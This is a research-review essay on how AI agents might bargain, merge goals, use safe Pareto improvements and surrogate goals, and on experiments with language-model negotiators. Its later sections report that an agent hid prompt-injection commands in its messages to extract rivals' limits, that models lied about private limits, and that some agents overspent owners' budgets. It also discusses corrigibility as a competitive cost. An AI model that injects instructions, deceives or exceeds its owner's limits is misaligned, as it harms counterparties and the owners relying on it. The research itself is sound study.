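Suppose a merged AI could pursue either the paperclip target, with an 80% chance of success, or the staple target, with a 79% chance. If it maximised the sum of the two utilities, it would always choose paperclips. The staple AI would foresee this and refuse to merge. Weighting the utilities differently might not help, because the AIs may not know in advance which goal will be easier.

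Both AIs would accept a fair coin toss, which gives one a 40% chance of success and the other 39.5%. But an AI that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss between two options to the better one. Dai concludes that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into one that is irrational by the usual definition.

Forum participants later suggested that the agents hold the lottery before building the successor. The agents bargain over the probability of each possible set of weights, draw one set at random, and build a successor that maximises the resulting weighted sum. If A is stronger, it can have a better chance in the draw. The successor can then be perfectly rational, because it never has to prefer a lottery.

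The agents need a draw that neither can rig. Suppose A's goal should win with probability 0.6. Each agent secretly picks a whole number from 0 to 99 and commits to it by publishing a hash of the number combined with a long random string. Both then reveal their numbers, add them and keep the last two digits. A's goal wins if the result is below 60. If at least one agent picked at random, the other can't influence the result. The agents must also agree that refusing to reveal a number counts as losing, or the second to reveal could back out after seeing that it had lost.

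They must also give up control of their resources before the draw. Otherwise, the loser could keep them and fight, as A could after losing the roll of the die.

### When the agents have different beliefs

In the July 2008 proposal, the successor would average the original AIs' beliefs as well as their goals. Dai's September post shows why averaging beliefs can also prevent a merger. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and trying a combination costs $1. Each values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of $1 at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but because their priors differ, they believe in different combinations.

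If they stay separate, each tries its own combination and expects 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance of being right. It would expect only 1.35 from trying one, less than the 2 it could get by using the dollar elsewhere, so it would leave the safe alone. Each AI would therefore expect to do better by not merging.

The mathematician Andrew Critch found a general way round this problem. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two players who build a machine to act for both of them. The players want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that they can't improve for either player without making it worse for the other. Critch proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal only if, at each step, the machine chooses the action that maximises

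w<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>A</sub> × E<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>B</sub> × P<sub>B</sub> × E<sub>B</sub>

for some pair of starting weights, w<sub>A</sub> and w<sub>B</sub>. P<sub>A</sub> is the probability that A's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, taking its own actions into account. E<sub>A</sub> is the payoff that A would expect from the action, according to A's own beliefs. P<sub>B</sub> and E<sub>B</sub> are the same for B.

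The machine therefore evaluates A's payoff using A's beliefs and B's payoff using B's, and never averages the two sets of beliefs. In the example of the safe, it could try both combinations, as the two AIs would have done separately.

The machine also gives more and more priority to whichever agent's beliefs predict its observations better. Suppose each agent starts with a weight of 0.5, and the machine observes something to which A gave a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.4. Multiplying each agent's weight by its probability gives 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, so A's weight rises to two-thirds and B's falls to one-third. After a second observation with the same probabilities, the weights are 80% and 20%. After ten such observations, A's weight is 99.9%.

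Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use a bet to explain why an agent's goals should count for more if its predictions were better. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27.

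A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. If Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always cuts the cake in half. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to one of them, whatever the cake's colour. When Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, they have nothing to bet on, so the weights stay fixed. Critch and Russell's theorem then reduces to an older one by John Harsanyi, under which the robot should maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

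B, the losing agent, will regret the bet. It agreed because it expected its predictions to be better than A's, but after ten bad ones it has almost no influence over the successor. Critch and Russell warn that such a contract works only if both sides stay willing to uphold it after the bets are settled. If A and B have handed over everything and shut down, neither is left to break it. But if they were acting for companies or governments, those principals would still exist and might try to take back control. Critch and Russell leave the case where principals keep some control over the successor to future work.

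The theorem also assumes that each agent knows what the other believes and doesn't want to revise its own beliefs in response. Two strangers would rarely be in this position. If B has seen evidence that A hasn't, A will want that evidence before it bets, and Critch suggests that A might give up some of its weight in exchange. Each agent would also have reason to exaggerate what it would get without a deal, or how much the machine's decisions affect it, to get a higher starting weight.

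The agents have to bargain over the starting weights. Critch points out that a policy that serves only A is also Pareto-optimal. The theorem doesn't guarantee either agent as much as its outside option would.

### What merging would mean for laws and human control

Dai returned to the subject in 2019 with the forum post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a response to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had compared people living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want their neighbours to obey the law and respect their property. Hanson argued that people could live well on their savings for a long time if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people.

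Dai objects that AIs able to merge their utility functions would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. If so, trying to make today's legal institutions last into the age of AI would probably be futile.

This conclusion depends on AIs being able to merge easily while people still rely on the law. One critic argues that the ability to coordinate will improve gradually, and that when people hand over control to AIs, the AIs may be only modestly better at coordinating than people are. People would then see power becoming more concentrated and could respond before AIs acted as a single agent. The critic adds that agents with different values and unequal power have usually found that they lose less by living under laws than by fighting. A related argument is that AIs might not want to seize people's property because this would make their own property less secure.

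Another participant pointed out that European powers often fought each other but still divided up much of Africa and Asia more or less peacefully. The rules between those powers did not protect the colonised peoples from disaster. AIs that never merged might likewise keep laws among themselves without extending them to people. Hanson's proposal therefore works only if the AIs have some reason to include people, whether or not Dai is right about merging.

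Dai's other implication concerns corrigible AIs, which let people shut them down or change how they work. A corrigible AI whose successors must also be corrigible seems unable to merge with an AI that isn't corrigible or that answers to different people. Dai expects the ability to coordinate to be an important part of competitiveness, so keeping AIs corrigible might put them at a disadvantage.

Suppose A is corrigible and B isn't, and B would get 40 from a merger and 30 from a fight. If A's owner can change the merged successor, the owner might make it serve A alone, leaving B with nothing. B should merge only if it thinks the chance of this is less than 25%. A's owner could reassure B by giving up the right to change the successor, but that would also give up the control that corrigibility was meant to preserve.

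Corrigibility is less of a disadvantage if a treaty or trade would bring nearly the same benefits as a merger. A corrigible AI could still swap star systems with its rival, for example, since neither would have to give the other's owner any control over its goals. Its owner could also approve a merger in advance. Nobody has measured how much better merging would be than the alternatives, because current AIs can't merge in the way Dai describes.

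## Limiting the damage if bargaining fails

Agents that can't agree on a treaty, a trade or a merger may end up fighting. They might agree beforehand to settle the dispute in a less harmful way if negotiation fails, as armies sometimes did by each sending one champion to fight.

A fight over the resource worth 100 is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. The harmless draw described earlier is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both would gain by replacing the fight with the draw. But suppose A has demanded 69 and is confident that B will back down and accept 31. If the agents agree to hold the draw whenever talks fail, B will no longer back down, because the draw is worth 40 to it. A can foresee this, so it refuses the agreement.

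A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents play a game that leaves each of them at least as well off, however they would have played the original. In its research agenda on the subject, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes the rough idea as reducing the costs of conflict but bargaining as if the costs were the same. A and B wouldn't have to agree on who would win, who would back down or what is fair.

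### Treating a harmless clash like a war

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with large oil reserves. Each leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and it can send an army or only the country's leader. A country that sends an army can invade one that doesn't, so both commissions will send armies. If both also demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

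The countries can improve on this by instructing their commissions not to raise armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war. A commission might follow the second instruction because its pay depends on doing so. Each country's instructions apply only if the other country gives matching ones. The table shows Aliceland's payoff first.

| Who demands the desert | Original game, with armies | Payoffs the commissions act on | What the countries get |
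|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. If they would have started a war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise nothing changes. Neither country had to estimate how likely a war was.

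This depends on the commissions fearing a harmless clash. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) argues that verifying that a decision-maker was really following altered goals would require a lot of insight into its reasoning. The paper proposes that the players make the decisions themselves through a token game. Each player writes down a move in private, and they reveal their moves together. The moves have no effect of their own, but the players have promised in advance which real actions will follow from each combination. Others can check afterwards whether the players kept these promises, so a court can enforce them, or the players may keep them to protect their reputations. Two agents too powerful for any court would need some other way to bind themselves.

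### Chicken with Concede

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies token games to a version of Chicken. Two players, A and B, can each dare or swerve. B can also concede, in which case A gets 8 and B gets 0, whatever A does. B will never concede because swerving is always better for B, even though conceding would produce the largest total payoff in the game.

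The two could agree that B will concede and that they will share the 8, but they might not agree on how to split it. If each expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects to get 5, but they can't both get 5 out of 8. They can play a token game instead. The table shows A's payoff first.

| A's move | B's move | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
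| Dare | Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve | Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve | Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Payments between the players make most of the new payoffs possible. If at least one player writes down "swerve", B concedes in the real game and A pays B part of its payoff of 8. A pays 3 if A wrote "dare" and B wrote "swerve", 5 if A wrote "swerve" and B wrote "dare", and 4 if both wrote "swerve". If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each.

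The agreement keeps some chance of a crash so that daring isn't always the better choice. If B conceded in this case too, leaving each player with 4, daring would be better than swerving whatever the other player did. Both would then dare and get 4, so a player that had expected 5 from the original game would reject the agreement.

The token game avoids this because it replaces every payoff v in the original with 0.5v + 2.5, which changes the scale of each player's utility but not the player's preferences. Two games are isomorphic if they differ only in this way and in the names of their moves. For instance, in both versions a player does equally well by daring or swerving if the other player dares one time in six.

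Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that agents play isomorphic games the same way. They also assume that agents ignore any action that is always worse than another, as conceding is for B. If both assumptions hold, neither player can lose by switching to the token game. If each is sure the other will swerve, each still expects 5, and if both are wrong, they lose 2 instead of 9. If each dares one time in six, the average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

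Some games have no unused value like the 8 from conceding. If B couldn't concede, every outcome except a crash would have a total payoff of 6, so the players couldn't raise one payoff without lowering the other. For such games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling a contract to an outsider before play. The players promise that if both write "dare", they will swerve in the real game and then pay 24 to whoever holds the contract. This leaves each with −9, the same as a crash, so they have as much reason as before to avoid both writing "dare". A buyer who thinks each player will dare one time in six would pay up to 0.67 for the contract, and the players keep that money whatever happens.

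The scheme works like insurance in reverse, since the players receive a fixed sum and pay out after a disaster. It assumes they can afford to pay, but two AIs that would otherwise destroy each other might have to promise more than they own, and a buyer might have no way to collect from them.

### How often a safe improvement exists

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often such improvements exist by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1.

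| Method | Improvement exists, without payments | Improvement exists, with payments | Both players can gain, with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a single outcome | 7.5% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Give representatives different goals | 6.4% | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Play a token game | 9.0% | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Token games with payments did far better than the other methods by the first measure. But in 33% of all games, this method could help only one player, while the other got what it would have got anyway. The second player loses nothing by agreeing, but it may demand something in return. If we count only games in which both players can gain, the method's advantage over the others is small.

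Payments also give the players more to disagree about. In almost two-thirds of the games where a token game with payments could help both players, the players preferred different versions of it. When representatives received different goals and no payments were possible, the players preferred different versions in only about 3% of the games where an improvement existed. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the choice between improvements the SPI selection problem. The players have to bargain over this choice too, but if they fail to agree, they only return to the original game.

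The payoffs were random rather than drawn from real disputes, so these percentages don't indicate how often two AI agents in conflict could find an improvement. The experiments also relied on the assumption that players would treat the new game like the old one.

### Programs that renegotiate

Agents that can read each other's programs have another option. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe programs that renegotiate after making incompatible demands. Each agent starts with a default program, which contains the demand it would have made anyway, and adds a procedure around it:

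1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, follow the default.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if the two defaults met.
3. If another outcome would be better for both, propose one. Carry it out if the other program proposes the same outcome, and otherwise follow the default.

Suppose that by default A demands 69 and B demands 49, which would lead to a fight. If both programs propose the harmless draw instead, each agent gains 10.

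The improved outcome can still involve conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their programs could renegotiate so that, if talks fail, each tries to take over without using the device.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that an agent never expects to lose by adding this procedure if it is certain that others won't punish it for doing so. The agent does better than under its default if the proposals match, and if they don't, others treat it just as they would have treated the default.

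The assumption about punishment matters because the draw can give B a reason to hold out. Suppose A demands 65. B would accept 35 if the alternative were a fight worth 30, but it will hold out if it can get 40 from the draw. A then gets 60 instead of 65. A can avoid this by offering the draw only if B demands what it would have demanded if A had refused to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this condition participation independence. To check it, A must be able to verify what B's program would have done if A had refused.

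Even this condition doesn't protect A from an agent that refuses to renegotiate and demands more from agents that are willing to. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider such behaviour implausible, because the other side's willingness to renegotiate makes no difference to an agent that won't renegotiate. The Center's agenda is more cautious, since an agent might deliberately ignore the details of A's program to avoid being exploited, and base its demand on something as crude as whether A uses safe Pareto improvements at all.

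### What renegotiation guarantees

The programs must also propose the same improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants choosing a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one assistant's owner and 1 to the other's, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, nobody meets and both owners get nothing.

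In a more flexible version, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on what the other program accepts. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both sides. The assistants can each hold out for their favourite slot and still include the third slot as a fallback. Offering it is fairly safe, because the other side gets only 1 from it, the same as it would get by giving in completely, and so has no reason to be more stubborn.

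Under assumptions like the earlier one about punishment, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents have no reason to leave out these fallbacks. If all the agents include them, each gets at least its lowest payoff across all efficient (Pareto-optimal) outcomes. In the meeting example, this guarantees each owner 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that agents don't always have an incentive to go beyond this minimum.

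The guarantee doesn't help A and B with their resource. Giving all 100 to either agent is efficient, so each is guaranteed only 0, which is less than the 50 and 30 they would respectively get from an ordinary fight. The guarantee is valuable when a fight would be worse than surrender, as it would be with a doomsday device. In less extreme conflicts, A and B could still agree to the draw, but they would have to rely on the riskier kind of offer that let B hold out for 40.

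The published version of the flexible program also has a flaw, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. It offers the fallback even to an agent that has become more aggressive in renegotiation, which leaves that agent little to lose. The Center thinks making the offer conditional would fix this but has not yet formally confirmed it.

### Surrogate goals

An agent can also limit the damage from threats by adding a surrogate goal to what it cares about. Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann published the idea in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which compares the surrogate goal to a honeypot, a decoy that attracts attackers.

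*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice wants Bob to leave a local market. She tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertising about his business if he stays. Bob could instruct his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to herself. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

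Suppose the advertising would cost Bob $1,000 in lost business, and his agent refuses 40% of such threats. If Alice always carries out a threat that fails, each threat costs Bob $400 on average. A surrogate goal reduces this loss to zero if Alice threatens to burn money instead. But Bob still has to leave the market the other 60% of the time, when his agent gives in, so the surrogate goal doesn't protect him from extortion.

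Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in, but this would make Alice worse off, so she might try to commit herself first. A surrogate goal leaves her bargaining position unchanged. With a surrogate goal, Bob also doesn't need to work out whether Alice was likely to threaten him, as he would if he offered to pay her to leave him alone.

### A test on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to threats to burn money the same way they respond to ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, then filtered and corrected them by hand. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

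They compared four methods:

- **A single prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **A three-step procedure** used separate conversations to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the matching ordinary threat, and respond to the translation.
- **A three-step procedure with a trained translator** worked in the same way, but used a model fine-tuned (given further training) for the second step.
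- **Fine-tuning** trained the model to respond to surrogate threats as it had previously responded to ordinary ones.

The three-step procedure has the advantage that the model never sees the surrogate threat when it decides whether to give in. If it did, it might refuse more often because it would know that the user would not be harmed.

The tests used old models: November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5.

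They sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the unmodified model had given in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step procedure was slightly behind, and the single prompt did much worse. This order was the same for every model, but GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that its three-step results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Unlike the single prompt, fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged.

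A surrogate goal shouldn't make an agent waste effort saving banknotes when nobody is threatening it. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with 1,216 further scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by about 1–5%, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The single prompt changed them by slightly more than 5% when the models reasoned before answering, and by more than 10% when they didn't.

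The single prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it didn't affect GPT-4's scores. The other methods had little or no effect on scores. The three-step procedure seems the best of the four, since it matched the ordinary responses almost as well as fine-tuning did and had fewer side effects.

The task was simpler than a real negotiation. The models could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. Their instructions were to give in to highly effective threats, because some models had seemed inclined never to give in. The experiment also had no threatener who had to choose between burning money and doing real harm. The results therefore show that developers could make even these old models behave as if they had a surrogate goal, but not that a surrogate goal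 would deflect a threat.

### Why a threat might still hit its original target

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes this will influence Bob's agent. Suppose the agent gives in to 60% of ordinary threats, and Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that its surrogate goal is fake. She then expects threatening to burn money to work only 54% of the time, so she does better to threaten Bob's business.

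Even if Alice fully believes in the surrogate goal, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat when both work equally well. To give her one, Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats. But if Alice doesn't understand surrogate goals and threatens him with advertising, his agent will refuse more often and he will suffer more harm.

Bob could also make surrogate threats cheaper to carry out. His agent might respond to a threat to burn $95 as it would to a threat to spend $100 on advertising. But *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) shows that a more attractive surrogate target worsens the threatened agent's bargaining position, because a threatener that loses less by carrying out its threat can demand more.

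Bob may not know how large a discount Alice needs because, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, one or both sides will usually lack perfect knowledge of how attractive each threat is. If Alice runs a competing business, for example, negative advertising might bring her customers, while burning money never would. Bob could offer too small a discount to remove the original threat, or give away more than necessary.

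Bob's agent doesn't necessarily need new preferences. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, it would only have to be as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible ordinary one. The three-step procedure is meant to achieve this. But Alice would have to verify that Bob's agent uses the procedure and that Bob can't switch it off once she has made the harmless surrogate threat.

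### Whether agents would play the new game in the same way

Every method in this section assumes that agents will bargain as they would have without it. That is reasonable for an ideal agent that cares only about payoffs, but actual agents may also respond to a game's description. The language models that Abels and colleagues tested weighted a partner's payoff very differently across settings. Those games weren't isomorphic, but the result is a reason to test the assumption before relying on it. If agents dared more often in the token version of Chicken because it felt less serious, they could lose much of its benefit.

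An agent may also become more aggressive before the game begins. If Bob knows that a surrogate goal will protect him from the worst threats, he might train his agent to make higher demands, much as people with insurance may take more risks. These higher demands make real damage more likely if Alice doesn't use the harmless threat.

Participation independence doesn't prevent this. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, an agent demands 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part in the improvement, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the counterpart wouldn't. A stricter requirement, which the Center calls foreknowledge independence, is that an agent's demands must be the same as if it had known in advance that its counterpart wouldn't take part. Some researchers think this is necessary, but the Center says the precise argument for it is unclear.

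It might help if Bob's agent adopts its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining decisions, because it will then set its demands while it still cares about the threats they might provoke. If Bob fixes the demands first, knowing that the threats won't hurt him, he has less reason to be careful.

### What remains unsolved

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. Its agenda leaves open when each agent would individually choose to take part. An improvement makes all the agents better off if they all adopt it and keep their demands the same, but each has to decide whether to adopt it without being sure what the others will do.

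The existing proofs assume that agents cannot influence each other's commitments. But in the races described earlier, an agent might announce its commitment first to change what the other does. In unpublished work, the Center has found that the main argument doesn't seem to depend on this assumption, but the Center still has to check this more precisely.

Oesterheld has also pointed out that showing a safe improvement is better than the default way of playing doesn't show that it is better than everything else the agents could do. In Chicken with Concede, for example, an agent that can bind itself to a token game might instead bind itself to daring. Renegotiation partly avoids this problem because the default can be any program, including one that always dares.

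Agents might also lose the ability to use these methods before they need them. For example, a hasty commitment to punish anyone who refuses a demand could rule out renegotiation. The Center's staff have found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. They therefore worry that early AIs may make such commitments by mistake, and they plan to test how often models recommend making them.

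Developers could make the same mistake while trying to keep AI safe. The Center imagines a company that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. That seems right only if the company can define a surrogate goal narrowly enough that the AI couldn't use the exception to justify other changes to its values.

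## How language-model agents negotiate today

Language models can already haggle over prices, rents and job offers, though today's AI agents can't merge and have few ways to prove to each other what they will do. Researchers have recorded more than 200,000 negotiations between language models. In most of these experiments, they tell each agent what a deal is worth to it, hide this from the other agent, and let the two exchange messages until they agree or run out of turns.

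### Friendly agents and forceful ones

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these experiments, a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each of several scenarios, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. Some negotiations were over a single price, such as that of a used chair. Others were over a job or rental contract with several terms, so both sides could gain by each conceding on different terms.

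The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents earned more points overall because they reached more deals, but they earned fewer points per deal than cold agents. Dominant agents got better terms but made fewer deals, which fits the risk-return trade-off described earlier. The instructions differed in more than tone, so these correlations don't prove that warmth itself produced the extra deals.

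Inject+Voss, one of the best agents at getting a good price, hid commands in its messages that made other agents reveal what they were prepared to offer. If an agent then proposed anything worse, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that. The theory of disclosure assumes that an agent can choose what to reveal, and this attack took away that choice. Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% for the satisfaction of the agents it dealt with.

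The agent that earned the most points in negotiations with several terms was instead instructed to analyse both sides' priorities at length before negotiating and to keep this analysis hidden. It also ranked in the top 1% for increasing the two sides' combined gains and had the second-highest satisfaction score.

### When one negotiator is stronger

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, bargain over 50 real products, from electronics to houses. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, with five buyer budgets, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost.

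To measure what a weak agent costs its owner, the researchers compared 39 cases in which all the relevant pairs of models had reached a deal. DeepSeek-R1 paid 7–14% less when it bought from a weaker model than when it bought from another copy of itself, while weaker models buying from DeepSeek-R1 paid 1–2% more. Deals averaged about $1.4 million, so these figures mostly reflect property sales.

The 14% is a fall in the sale price, although Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes it as lost profit. Profit would fall by a larger percentage, because the seller's costs stay the same. If a product costs the seller 70 and normally sells for 100, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from 30 to 16.

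Some agents also exceeded their owners' spending limits. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900. Of the nine models, all of which are now old, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget most often, in almost 12% of cases, while several others did so in less than 3%.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real goods. In December 2025, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals were not carried out. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent.

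For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were substantial, since the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' higher asking prices.

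The owners didn't notice that Haiku had put them at a disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results from Haiku. Anthropic surveyed only the owners, so the experiment doesn't show whether a Haiku agent could tell that it was dealing with a stronger negotiator.

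*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) compares models with people. It covers 167 sessions involving students from a business-school negotiation course and more than 25,000 negotiations among 13 models. When GPT-5 negotiated a property price with students, it took 60.3% of the gains from the deal. In a job negotiation with seven terms, the students took 53.8%, which was not significantly different from an even split.

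The models also differed in how well they could calculate. GPT-5.2 got its calculations right every time, but GPT-4.1 did so only 5.4% of the time. An agent that miscalculates what a deal is worth may unintentionally misstate its interests.

### Lies about private limits

A language model judge in the same project checked the transcripts for lies. The lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, about 34% for GPT-5.2 and about 11% for Grok 4. Models often lied more when they negotiated only about price. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23% in negotiations over several terms to 50% in those over price alone. Zhu, Cui and colleagues suggest this is because a negotiator arguing only about price relies mostly on claims the other side can't check, such as claims about its costs or other offers.

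In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) varied whether each agent knew the other's limit, meaning the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. Sometimes both agents knew each other's limits, sometimes only one knew the other's, and sometimes neither did. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each bargained with copies of themselves 320 times over groceries and other cheap goods. A judge model scored honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness, with 2 for an agent that kept quiet without misleading anyone.

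When only one agent knew both limits, it usually misled the other but seldom told an outright lie, with average scores between 1.0 and 1.3. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, scoring between 2.2 and 2.7 on a scale where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 3 meant tending to believe them.

With all five models, the less-informed agent got the better price, which is the opposite of what theory predicts. For example, when only the seller knew both agents' limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 70% of the gains as the buyer. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think that the uninformed agent opened with an ambitious offer and the informed agent made concessions towards it. If so, the informed agent failed to use its extra information to its advantage.

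Training can make agents better at exploiting what they know. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own gains as a buyer or a seller. It got better prices and became less honest, although the training didn't directly reward deception. One trained seller got an average price higher than the goods were worth to the untrained buyer. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and total gains fell by up to 14% of what was available.

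Other agents revealed too much. Zhu, Sun and colleagues told buyer agents not to disclose their budgets unless necessary, but many disclosed them as soon as the seller asked. Sellers then raised their demands towards the budget, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. In Anthropic's market, the agent that bought the folding bike for $65 had said in its first message that it could spend up to $100.

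None of these agents could prove its limits, so asking for proof would have achieved little. Models might not insist on proof even if it were available, since in the earlier experiment an unsupported claim about secure hardware made them disclose more on average.

### When exact information makes deals worse

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents make better deals when they know more about each other. They gave ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, different amounts of accurate information about the other side. At each level of information, every model took part in 90 trades of two resources, 90 negotiations over a single price and 30 auctions, always against copies of itself.

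In the trades, agents with partial information knew which resource the other agent valued more, and agents with exact information knew how much the other agent valued each resource. In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. With partial information, they knew the order of the buyers' values and the order of the sellers' costs. With exact information, they knew the actual values and costs. The table shows what percentage of the possible gains the agents achieved.

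| Task | Model | Partial information | Exact information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

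In the trades, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 were already close to the maximum with partial information. Knowing the exact values mainly helped GPT-6 Sol propose deals that increased its own share but reduced the total. In markets that gave the second agent more opportunity to do this, exact information raised its gains by 11 percentage points and lowered the first agent's by 22.5. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 had missed good trades with partial information, and exact information helped them more than it hurt.

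The auctions failed the same way A and B do when one demands 65 and the other 45. With exact information, sellers generally asked for more and buyers offered less. A buyer and a seller who could both have gained then missed the deal because the buyer's bid was below the seller's price and neither could revise.

In the negotiations over a single price, partial information meant knowing only that some price would suit both sides, which two agents could learn from the secure computation described earlier. With this information and four messages to exchange, copies of GPT-5.1 still failed to agree in 30% of cases. Exact information cut the failure rate to 7% but made the deals much more lopsided.

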